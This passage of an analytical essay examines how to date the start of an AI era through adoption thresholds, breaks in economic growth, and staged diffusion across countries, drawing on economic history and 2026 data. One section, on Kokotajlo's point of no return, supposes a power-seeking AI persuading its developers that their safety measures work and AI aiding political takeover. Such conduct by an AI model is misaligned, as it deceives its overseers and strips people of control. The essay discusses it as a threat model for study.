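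Defenders can reply that the criterion counts only people whom the technology *could* affect, but then the date depends on what "could" means. Full diffusion of electricity is decades away if households in Chad far from any power line count, and comes sooner if only households near a line do. Even a nearby line doesn't guarantee use, since about 23% of American farms close to one had no electricity in the house in 1945. *Tracking SDG 7* estimates that only 22% of the households now without electricity earn enough to pay for a basic supply. If the criterion excludes the other 78% because they can't afford it, then by that standard every technology is fully diffused among the people who can afford it.

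The technology also changes while it spreads. Much of the electric power in American factories in 1919 still ran group drive, in which one motor turned a shaft that powered several machines, and some older plants kept a motor turning the original long shafts until the 1960s. A home counts as electrified whether it has a single bulb or an electric kitchen. Of the roughly two billion people who cook mainly with wood, charcoal and other polluting fuels, at least 1.3 billion must have electricity. AI is changing much faster. The chatbots of 2022 will never reach everyone, because people have already moved on to their successors. But if any use of any AI counts, full diffusion could arrive while most people use chatbots only for simple tasks such as translating a menu.

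The date also comes too late for anyone who has to act on it. When the American government began lending for rural power lines, about nine farms in ten had no electricity. If it had waited for full diffusion, it would have had nothing left to do. The delay also did lasting harm, and much of electricity's effect on rural counties was determined long before the last farm was connected. Lewis and Severnini found that by 2000, forty years after nearly every farm had power, the rural counties that got it early were 15% more populous than similar counties that got it late.

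A saturation rule removes some of these problems by starting the era when use reaches, say, 90% of its eventual ceiling. If AI use levels off at 60% of adults, the era starts at 54%, so people who never adopt AI can't delay the date indefinitely. The slowest adopters can't either, because use that follows a logistic curve always reaches 90% of its ceiling, even though it never quite reaches the ceiling itself. The rule doesn't address the changing technology, though, and it gives a later date than a majority threshold whenever the ceiling is above about 56%.

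The ceiling is also known only afterwards, and a wrong guess can move the date by years. If everyone eventually gets electricity, the world passed the 90% mark some time between 2015, when about 13% of people had none, and 2024. If access stays at 92%, the threshold is 90% of that, or about 83%, which the world had already passed in 2010. A flat or falling stretch doesn't prove that use has reached its ceiling either. By 1940, the share of farms with telephones had been falling for two decades, long enough to meet almost any test of saturation. An observer could reasonably have concluded that it had peaked at about 39% and dated saturation to 1920 or earlier. By 1945 the share was back up to 31.8%, and telephones eventually reached nearly every farm in the country.

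## Dating by a break in economic growth

Under the trend-break criterion, the era begins with a lasting rise in economic growth, regardless of how many people use AI. If a few laboratories and automated factories made the world economy grow five times as fast, the era would have begun even if most people had never used a chatbot.

People usually define transformative AI by comparing it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those revolutions happened thousands of years apart and had little in common, but output grew far faster after each than before, so a similar break in growth could mark the start of a transformative AI era.

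### Proposed thresholds

Ajeya Cotra thinks of transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, according to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). World output has been growing by about 3% a year, so this would mean growth of roughly 30%. Davidson used the same figure for "explosive growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines do all the work, output could grow nearly as fast as computing power has under Moore's Law, which they put at 20 to 30% a year. The economy would double in 3.8 years at 20% growth and in 2.6 years at 30%.

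Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. If governments banned such software the day after its release, it would still be transformative AI, even though growth stayed at 3%. Her test uses a growth rate to describe a system, so it belongs with the first-instance criterion. A trend-break test is met only after growth has risen.

The choice of threshold can move the date by more than a decade. Suppose world growth starts at 3% and the growth rate itself doubles every five years. Growth passes 4% after two years, 20% after 14 and 30% after 17.

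Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a rule in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) for telling a slow transition from a fast one. The transition is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so in a slow transition people would see several years of extraordinary growth before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts checked whether estimates of past world output fit the slow pattern, with the periods scaled up. The only likely exceptions it found were before 3000 BC, when the estimates are little better than guesses.

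However, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on output until just before it dominates the economy. A comment under the post works out when this happens. It assumes that AI can replace people in any job, so total output is human output, fixed at 100, plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output rises from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1, so the total had already doubled from about 100 to 200, and the transition is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 112.5 to 225, and in the four years before that, AI had added only about 12%. In this second case, AI could have been improving steadily for ten years, but output would have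 given almost no warning.

### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked for earlier breaks of this kind in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He found that three modes of steady growth were a good fit for estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. In his model, output in the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, but the world as a whole has not grown that fast because it still mixes farming and industry.

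Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If that happened again, output would double in weeks. Hanson thought his figures "weakly" suggested that such a mode could appear within a century. The qualifier is needed because two transitions are a very small sample and there are no measurements of output from the Stone Age.

It is unclear whether the record of economic growth contains breaks. David Roodman fitted a single curve to roughly the past ten thousand years, with growth speeding up as the economy gets larger. If growth has always been accelerating in this way, there is no old level for it to break from. According to Kokotajlo, the median projection of Roodman's model reaches infinity in 2047, and growth would pass Cotra's threshold in about 2037. However, growth over the past century has fallen behind the curve, which some people take as a sign that the acceleration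 has ended.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether American data showed that an acceleration in growth was coming. He argued that the answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs to production, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that it takes up a growing share of their costs, and the economy increasingly grows at the pace of its fastest-improving part. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and better computers eventually add hardly anything to growth.

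Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers, and information capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth rises for decades and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore contains no event that starts the acceleration, so Nordhaus had to choose a threshold, which he set at annual growth of 20%.

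Nordhaus then derived six signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in data that mostly ended in 2014 or 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the lab's update of 1 July 2026.

| Sign | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
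|---|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to track |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, since theory doesn't settle which way the ratio should move |
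| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus reached his "century away" estimate by extending trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was near 40% and rising by about half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80% in about 2100. This projection depends on a constant rate of increase, but whether change will accelerate is the question in dispute. His tests are better evidence that no singularity was under way in 2015 than that none would come before 2100.

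The lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. Even these ratings overstate the evidence. An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it falls in the top fifth of the range that the lab's model expects without a transformation, so two or three of the twelve should qualify by chance. The lab also compares today's values with a trend that it holds flat after 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its earlier pace can count as strong evidence. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, fit this pattern. They may be moving in the direction Nordhaus's theory predicts, but neither has broken its earlier trend.

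### When the industrial revolution began

Economic historians still disagree about when the industrial revolution started, even though it should have an agreed date if any transition does. They have studied it for well over a century, and the growth that followed is not in doubt.

The traditional date of 1760 for the start of the Industrial Revolution comes from the historian Arnold Toynbee, whose *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England* appeared in 1884, after his death. He described England as it was then, before the great inventions changed manufacturing, and what replaced it. He used evidence about machines, farms, laws and the condition of workers, and had no national accounts to work from.

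Early estimates of British output showed a sharp acceleration. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per person grew by about 1.1% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 1.6% over the next thirty years. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley argued that these figures were far too high. The older indices had given too much weight to cotton, which was growing very fast, when most people still worked in farming, building and traditional crafts. With new weights, Crafts got about 0.35% and 0.5% for the same periods. On these figures, Britain had no sudden take-off in the 18th century, and rapid growth came well after the famous inventions.

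*When Did Growth Begin?*, by Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, moves the start in the other direction. It estimates productivity in England from 1250 to 1870, mainly from wages and population. Wages alone would be misleading, since they rose after the Black Death simply because fewer workers shared the same land. The economists therefore estimated how much wages normally fell as population rose, and counted only the remaining wage changes as productivity growth. They found no productivity growth before 1600, then about 4% a decade until 1810 and 18% a decade after that.

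| Start | What changed then |
|---|---|
| 1600 | English productivity began to grow, by about 0.4% a year |
| 1760 | Toynbee's dividing line, just before the main inventions |
| 1810 | English productivity growth rose to about 1.7% a year |
| About 1850 | World output growth picked up, by Kokotajlo's reading of Roodman's series |

These dates are 250 years apart, but they are compatible because each describes a different quantity or a different size of change. Even someone who accepted every figure in *When Did Growth Begin?* would have to choose between 1600, when growth began, and 1810, when it quadrupled. Requiring AI to match the industrial revolution therefore doesn't specify which of these breaks it has to match.

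### How long a break takes to show

Historians can look at centuries of data, but anyone trying to date a break as it happens has only a few noisy years. A simple calculation shows how serious the problem is. Suppose growth varies from year to year around a known average, with standard deviation σ, and that one year's growth has no bearing on the next. The average of n years then has a standard error of σ/√n. If growth rises permanently by d points, the rise amounts to two standard errors, a common standard for taking a result seriously, once

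n = (2σ/d)²

The table uses a σ of 2 percentage points, which is roughly right for the United States.

| Permanent rise in yearly growth | Years until it equals two standard errors | Years for a 98% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 | 256 |
| 1 point | 16 | 64 |
| 2 points | 4 | 16 |
| 4 points | 1 | 4 |
| 20 points | Under 1 | Under 1 |

The last column is needed because the formula understates how long detection takes. After 16 years, a real 1-point rise has only an even chance of passing the test, because random variation is as likely to lower the measured rise as to increase it. To be nearly certain of passing, the rise must equal four standard errors, which takes four times as long.

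A break is harder to detect in real data. Economists have to estimate the old average, and if they use the previous 30 years, the 16-year wait becomes 34. Good and bad years also tend to cluster, so each extra year adds less information than the formula assumes. An analyst who doesn't know when the break happened also has to try many possible dates, one of which may look like a break by chance.

The formula suggests that people living through the industrial revolution couldn't have detected it in yearly growth figures, even if they had kept them. Crafts's figures imply that growth rose by about 0.35 percentage points around 1780. With σ at 2, detecting that rise would have taken 131 years, until about 1910, if growth had stayed at the new rate.

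It is hard to tell whether a large rise in growth is permanent. The American economy shrank in 2020 and then grew by about 6% in 2021, roughly 4 percentage points above its usual rate, because it was recovering from the pandemic. The one-year test in the table would have counted this as the start of a new era. American productivity also grew unusually fast for about ten years from the mid-1990s, as firms adopted computers and the internet, and then slowed again. A growth threshold of 20 or 30% avoids most of these false alarms, since no large economy has ever grown that fast for long, but it may give a date many years after growth began to rise.

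### Bottlenecks

Some economists expect little or no break for a long time, even if AI becomes very good at many tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that the tasks we can't improve may limit growth more than the ones we can. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since developed the idea and call those tasks weak links. For example, a new medicine may need a promising molecule, a clinical trial and a factory. Even if AI finds the molecule in a minute, patients still have to wait for the trial.

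The argument is about elasticity again, this time between tasks. Suppose AI can do tasks that make up a share s of spending and lets the economy carry out x times as many of them. If the elasticity is one half, output rises to

1/(s/x + 1 − s)

times its old level. When AI can do half of all tasks and makes them 10 times as abundant, output rises by 82%. Making them 10,000 times as abundant raises it by just under 100%. However good AI gets at its half, it can double the economy only once.

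That doubling, spread over twenty years, adds about 3.5 points a year to growth, which then falls back unless AI learns new tasks. This would be a huge change but would not meet a criterion that requires a lasting shift. If AI could do 90% of tasks, output could rise at most tenfold. If that rise took twenty years and ordinary growth continued at 3%, the economy would grow by about 16% a year, still below Nordhaus's 20%.

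Nordhaus found some support for this in data on American prices and spending across 89 categories of consumption since 1929. Purchases of the goods whose prices fell fastest did not rise enough to maintain those goods' share of spending, so spending shifted slightly toward slower-improving goods. This shift lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The argument weakens as fewer tasks remain unautomated. Those tasks also become more expensive, which gives firms a strong reason to automate them next. Growiec and Prettner expect the change to come when machines can do every essential task, because machines then replace human labor instead of depending on it, and growth no longer depends on population size. Both sides could be right about different periods. Growth might rise only modestly while AI takes over the first nine-tenths of the work, then jump as it takes over the rest.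 In that case, a trend-break test would date the start of the era to the last stage of automation, long after most people's jobs had changed.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo has a more basic objection to using economic growth. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risks, and that this point could well come before growth speeds up.

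One of his reasons is cost. To accelerate the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that cost a million dollars a day could still be worth running as an adviser to a political faction. Another is speed, since new products need testing, factories and customers, whereas political or military takeovers have sometimes taken only a year or two. A power-seeking AI system might not need to take over anything at first if it persuaded its developers that their safety measures worked. Governments might also keep the best AI for themselves, in which case economic output would not reflect its abilities.

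His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity.

A critic commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post argued that growth of 0.14% a year was already high by historical standards, so an observer in 1700 could have noticed that something was happening. Someone replied that 1700 was about the first time anyone could have noticed, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. They compared it to a future in which American output doubles in 15 years and then in seven. An observer would begin to suspect a new mode of growth only at the end of the seven-year doubling, when it might be too late to act.

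Christiano gives a better reason to expect growth to accelerate before AI is capable of taking over. He argues that before anyone builds such an AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, and people will have used it to make money. The economy would then be changing quickly before the most dangerous systems existed. This is plausible if companies sell their best models and customers can use them promptly, but less so if AI improves much faster than firms can reorganise. The slow electrification of factories suggests that reorganising might take firms years.

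Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years later, and says this shows that the two are only loosely connected. That is a good argument against governments using growth figures as a warning. It is a weaker argument against using growth to date an era, since historians may reasonably want to know when the economy changed even if the important decisions came earlier. The point of no return would also be very hard to date. In Kokotajlo's example, it was still unclear in about 1000 which culture would dominate the world and fairly clear by 1700, a range of seven centuries.

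### The figures for 2026

Judged by the high thresholds, the era has not begun. World growth is far below 20%, and the United States, which has the largest AI companies, is growing at a rate that would have been unremarkable in the 1960s. It is still unclear whether a much smaller break has started there.

The estimate of annualized US economic growth in the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the upward revision to investment came mainly from new figures for software prices. The 0.9-point change in growth is almost as large as the break people are looking for, and another estimate is due on 23 December. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. A chart in Courtenay Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first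 quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Forecasts made from early data put growth in the current quarter at 2.9% (Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, 2026).

For comparison, American growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which discussed the first estimate for that quarter. It reported that AI investment made a large contribution to growth, partly offset by imports of the equipment. Building data centres raises output during construction, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. Even a much larger boom of this kind would therefore be weak evidence of a break in growth.

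Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter and has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus's theory predicts a fall in this share.

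Economists read these figures differently. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Erik Brynjolfsson thought productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" after years of investment. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated productivity growth for the same year at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab that tracks Nordhaus's signs, and the lab's July update found that productivity growth had not broken from recent levels.

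Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a more detailed case against a boom in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He thinks firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their numbers fall. That would raise output per hour by slowing the growth in hours, without any new technology. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output itself accelerated. Luck also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of productivity that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. It grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

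Luck then compared industries and found that none of six measures of AI exposure predicted where productivity had accelerated, while the industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the early part of the rise. But his industry productivity data end in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, so they can't rule out a later effect. The strong output growth in the third quarter also fits his account less well than the earlier years do.

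*US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026), a Reuters analysis from October, reached a similar conclusion about overall growth. It reports that economists put underlying US growth at around 2%, and that the Congressional Budget Office expects about 1.8% because the population is growing more slowly. In February, the budget office had already allowed for some gain from AI, according to CSIS. AI could therefore raise output per worker without speeding up overall growth, if the gain only offset slower growth in the number of workers.

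The detection formula gives a rough estimate of when there might be enough productivity data to show whether growth has broken from its trend. Productivity growth has risen by 0.7 percentage points since 2019. If it varies by about 1.5 points from year to year, that rise is only 1.2 standard errors, and it would have to last until about 2038 to reach two standard errors.

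## Whether the transition can be staged across nations and sectors

The growth figures for 2026 come mostly from the United States. Even a clear break in them would not show whether the era had begun in Brazil or Chad, or in American construction. If the era can begin at different times in different countries or sectors, the transition is staged, and each start date applies only to a particular country or sector.

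### One event or many

A singularity could have one date for the whole world if the leader got so far ahead that its decisions bound everybody else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". Even without such a lead, it could have one date if trade and copying spread the change to every country within a year or two.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a rival copies everything the leader does, six months late. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2.8 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, or 67 million times as capable. Anyone who shares Vinge's expectation of a change within days or months is assuming a rate close to weekly doubling. If capability doubles every four months instead, there is much less reason to think that the date the first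 actor makes the transition also marks the transition for everyone else.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "most of humanity won't take part" in a singularity, in one of several comments on Vinge's idea that Hanson collected in the 1990s. He argued that any singularity stops being singular once a "resistive term", meaning glitches and failures of power or support, is added to the equation. If a small group did move beyond view, he thought the rest of humanity would barely be aware of it. The group would also still depend on everyone else for physical power, and would have to protect itself from their envy.

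Kendiukhov's equation for growth to infinity, dA/dt = kA², shows how much a resistive term can do. Subtracting a term that grows faster than kA² gives

dA/dt = kA² − rA³

and growth now stops when A reaches k/r. If r is a tenth of k, machines level off at ten times human intelligence, and if r is a millionth of k, at a million times. Benford is therefore right that a resistive term of this kind removes the infinity, but what remains could still be enough to transform everyone's life.

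His claim that most people would barely notice also assumes that the group's advantages stay inside the group. The industrial revolution is a counterexample. British mill owners were a small group too, but their cloth took much of the Indian market in the 19th century, when India still had few mills of its own. Indian hand-weavers were affected by the industrial revolution decades before their country took part in it. The two positions can therefore both be right about the same transition, because it can have one early date for being affected and many later dates for taking part.

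### Rostow's take-offs

The best-known attempt to date a staged transition is Walt Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). Rostow, an economic historian, thought that each country passed through a short "take-off", after which growth sustained itself, and he dated each take-off separately.

| Country | Take-off |
|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 |
| France | 1830–1860 |
| United States | 1843–1860 |
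| Germany | 1850–1873 |
| Japan | 1878–1900 |
| Russia | 1890–1914 |
| India and China | From 1952, outcome still open |

Rostow's main sign of a take-off was a jump in investment, from 5% of national income or less to more than 10%. He also required at least one fast-growing manufacturing industry, and institutions that could keep growth going. The investment figures reflect how much growth is needed to outpace population. If it takes about $3.50 of capital to produce an extra dollar of yearly output, investing 5% of income makes the economy grow by 1.4% a year. If the population also grows by 1.4%, income per person doesn't rise. With the same population growth, investing 10% makes the economy grow by 2.9% a year, and income per person doubles in about 50 years.

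At a conference in 1960, Simon Kuznets, who had done much to create national income accounting, compared Rostow's claim with the available statistics and did not find the jump in investment. In the countries with usable data, the investment share had risen slowly over many decades, and output growth had not sped up during the take-off years as a doubling of investment would imply. In Britain, investment seems to have reached 10% of income only around the middle of the 19th century, with the railways. Kuznets also complained that Rostow had defined the stages too loosely for anyone to tell a take-off from the periods before and after it.

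Kuznets's criticism undermines the exact years much more than the order. Nobody disputes that Britain industrialised before Japan, or Japan before India, and one country can start later than another even if both start gradually. But the order is reliable only if the error in each date is small compared with the gap between the countries. This is true of Britain and Japan, which are almost a century apart in Rostow's table, but hardly true of the United States and Germany, which are seven years apart.

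Investment would also be a poor guide to where an AI era had started. Spending on data centres shows where companies install the machines, but people can use them from another continent.

### Random starts and catching up

In *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000), the economist Robert Lucas dropped the idea of a visible jump. He assumed that countries begin to grow at random dates and then catch up because they can use what the leaders already know.

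- The leader starts in 1800 and grows at a constant rate α, so its income is y_L = y₀·e^(α(t−1800)).
- Every other country stays at y₀ until it starts. Its chance of starting in any year is λ, so the share still waiting at time t is e^(−λ(t−1800)).
- Once a country has started, its income y grows at the rate α + β·ln(y_L/y).

Under the last rule, a country grows faster the further behind it is. If G is the gap, ln(y_L/y), then dG/dt = −βG, so the gap shrinks by a constant proportion each year. With β at 0.025, the gap halves about every 28 years.

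The table shows one run, with α at 2% and β at 0.025.

| Country starts in | Leader's income at that date, as a multiple of the country's | Growth in the first year | Income 50 years later, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 2.7 | 4.5% | 75% |
| 1900 | 7.4 | 7.0% | 56% |
| 1950 | 20 | 9.5% | 42% |
| 2000 | 55 | 12.0% | 32% |

If λ is 1% a year, half of all countries have started by 1869 and 86% by 2000, but the share doesn't reach 99% until about 2260.

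In this run, the world becomes less equal for a long time, although every country that starts is catching up. The countries still waiting fall further behind the leader each year, and inequality declines only once most of them have started. A widening gap in the early years of a transition is therefore poor evidence that some countries will never take part.

The model predicts that incomes converge after countries start. *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution* (Lucas, 2009) limits a later version to open economies and makes the same prediction. In both versions, a country's start date is nearly all one needs to know about it. If the world worked like this, a list of start dates would be a complete account of a staged transition.

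### Arrival and depth

Data on particular technologies suggest that start dates leave out much of how a technology spreads. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster.

Their method uses the shape of each country's diffusion curve. If we plot the amount of a technology in use, such as the number of telephone lines relative to income, the curves for different countries look much alike. Some lie further to the right because the technology arrived later, and some lie lower because people use less of it. Each curve climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so we can estimate the arrival date from its bend even where early records are missing.

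*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures how far the adoption curves for 25 technologies in 139 countries are shifted to the right, meaning later adoption, and down, meaning less intensive use. The average adoption lag was 42 years. The difference in lags between rich and poor countries had shrunk over 200 years, but the difference in intensity of use had grown. Non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted only 47% as intensively as Western countries did, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for old ones.

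When and how widely countries adopt technology also affects their income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in technology accounted for about three-quarters of that increase. Late arrival of technologies explained much of the divergence in the 19th century, and shallow use explained the divergence in the 20th. They criticise Lucas's model for allowing only stagnation or strong convergence, which leaves out countries that start to grow but stay behind.

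Less intensive use of a technology delays every milestone after first use. If a country adopts a technology in the same year as the leader, its adoption lag is zero. But if it uses the technology 47% as intensively, and use grows by 5% a year in both countries, it reaches any given level of use about 15 years after the leader.

Newer technologies may be spreading faster and more evenly. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including digital ones and renewable energy. The average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Developing economies still used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but this gap showed signs of closing for the newest technologies. Some of the fall in lags could be an artefact, because a technology invented in 2005 can't yet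 have a lag of 30 years, and the slowest countries may not have adopted it at all. The signs of a closing gap in intensity of use are more relevant to AI, which most people also reach through phones and computers.

The order in which countries adopt has been fairly stable from one technology to the next. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries that rank high in the use of one technology usually rank high in others. They also found that the spread of a technology doesn't follow a logistic curve when depth of use is counted, so the interval formula for threshold dates works for shares of users but not necessarily for how much they use the technology.

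### What the Anthropocene dispute was about

Geologists have had to decide whether a change that happens in stages can have a single date when considering the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch in which human activity dominates the Earth's surface. Under their rules, a formal epoch begins at the same moment everywhere, and its start has to be a level they can find in mud, rock or ice around the world.

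The Anthropocene Working Group, a panel geologists set up in 2009, looked for a worldwide marker and settled on a start around 1950. Hydrogen-bomb tests in the following years spread plutonium across the planet, and in 2023 the group proposed the sediment of Crawford Lake in Ontario as the reference site.

Critics, among them the archaeologist Matt Edgeworth and the ecologist Erle Ellis, replied that people had transformed different places at very different times. Farmers cleared forests in parts of Europe and China thousands of years ago, while some regions changed little until the 20th century. Some of the critics preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", which doesn't need to start everywhere at once. Geologists already use the word for long, uneven changes, such as the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago.

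In March 2024, the subcommission responsible for the most recent period of geological time voted 12 to 4 against making the Anthropocene a formal epoch. Some members disputed the conduct of the vote, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result. The union said that people would go on using the term informally. The vote did not cast doubt on human influence over the planet, and many of those who voted no objected to a start in 1950 because they thought that influence was much older.

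If plutonium marks a single start date for the Anthropocene, geologists in Kenya and Canada will agree on whether a layer of mud belongs to the epoch. The marker does not have to be important in itself, and plutonium did very little to transform the planet. But this date places the industrial revolution and nearly all the forest clearance in history before the supposed epoch of human influence. A start date that varies by place matches each place's history, but then the year 1800 is inside the Anthropocene in one valley and outside it in the next.

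AI has a possible marker of the same kind in the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It happened at one moment for the whole world, and historians will have no trouble finding it in the records. The date would help sort essays into those written before and after students could easily get a chatbot to write them, but it would be nearly useless for working out when AI changed hospitals in Kenya.

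### AI use by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates what share of each country's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product during the quarter. The table adds 2025 figures from THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) and The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. The later figures come from Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* and ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*.

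| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
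| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

With a majority threshold, the era of AI use had begun in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore by the first half of 2025. Ireland, France and Norway were within a percentage point of the threshold by the middle of 2026. The United States would reach it in late 2028 at its latest pace of 1.7 points a quarter, and the Global South would reach it in early 2037 at 0.8 points a quarter. These are straight-line projections, and use may well speed up before it slows, but they imply a gap of about twelve years between the first countries and the Global South.

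The United States is usually at or near the frontier in studies of technology diffusion, but here it ranks 21st. ITPro quotes Microsoft's explanation that "frontier capability does not automatically produce broad diffusion". The era probably starts in an American laboratory if it is dated from the first system of a kind, but in the United Arab Emirates if it is dated from when most people in a country use AI.

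South Korea's share rose by more than half in about a year. According to The Decoder, Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI-made cartoon images, and models that had become much better at Korean. GPT-3.5 scored 16 points on the national college entrance exam and GPT-5 scored 100. A useful chatbot, then, arrived later for Koreans than for English speakers, although the product had been available to both.

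#### Whether the South is falling behind

Microsoft reports that the gap between North and South is widening. It grew from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, while the ratio between the two shares hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.78. The gap in percentage points would also widen if both groups were following the same S-shaped curve with the South a few years behind, because the North would reach the steep part first.

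The delay in years is more relevant to dating. At its latest pace, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level. That is much shorter than the average adoption lag of more than 40 years for earlier technologies, though a lag in first use and a lag in the share of users are different measures. The delay also seems to be growing, since the odds that a working-age person used AI rose by 36% in the North and 28% in the South over the period in the table.

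These estimates are uncertain for some large countries. They rely mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft's own products, and The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that consolidated data were lacking for Russia, Iran and China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) gives a similar warning. Microsoft put China at 16.4% in the first quarter, but Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* notes that official Chinese statistics give a much higher figure. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft plans to count more AI services in its next report, which should raise China's rate in particular. If the true Chinese rate were 40%, the worldwide share would be about four percentage points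 higher, and much of the gap between South and North would disappear.

#### How much and for what

Forsal.pl points out that a single visit to one of 19 AI tools counts as use. The table therefore records the arrival of AI and some breadth of use, but not depth. According to Comin and Mestieri's evidence, depth is where poor countries have fallen behind.

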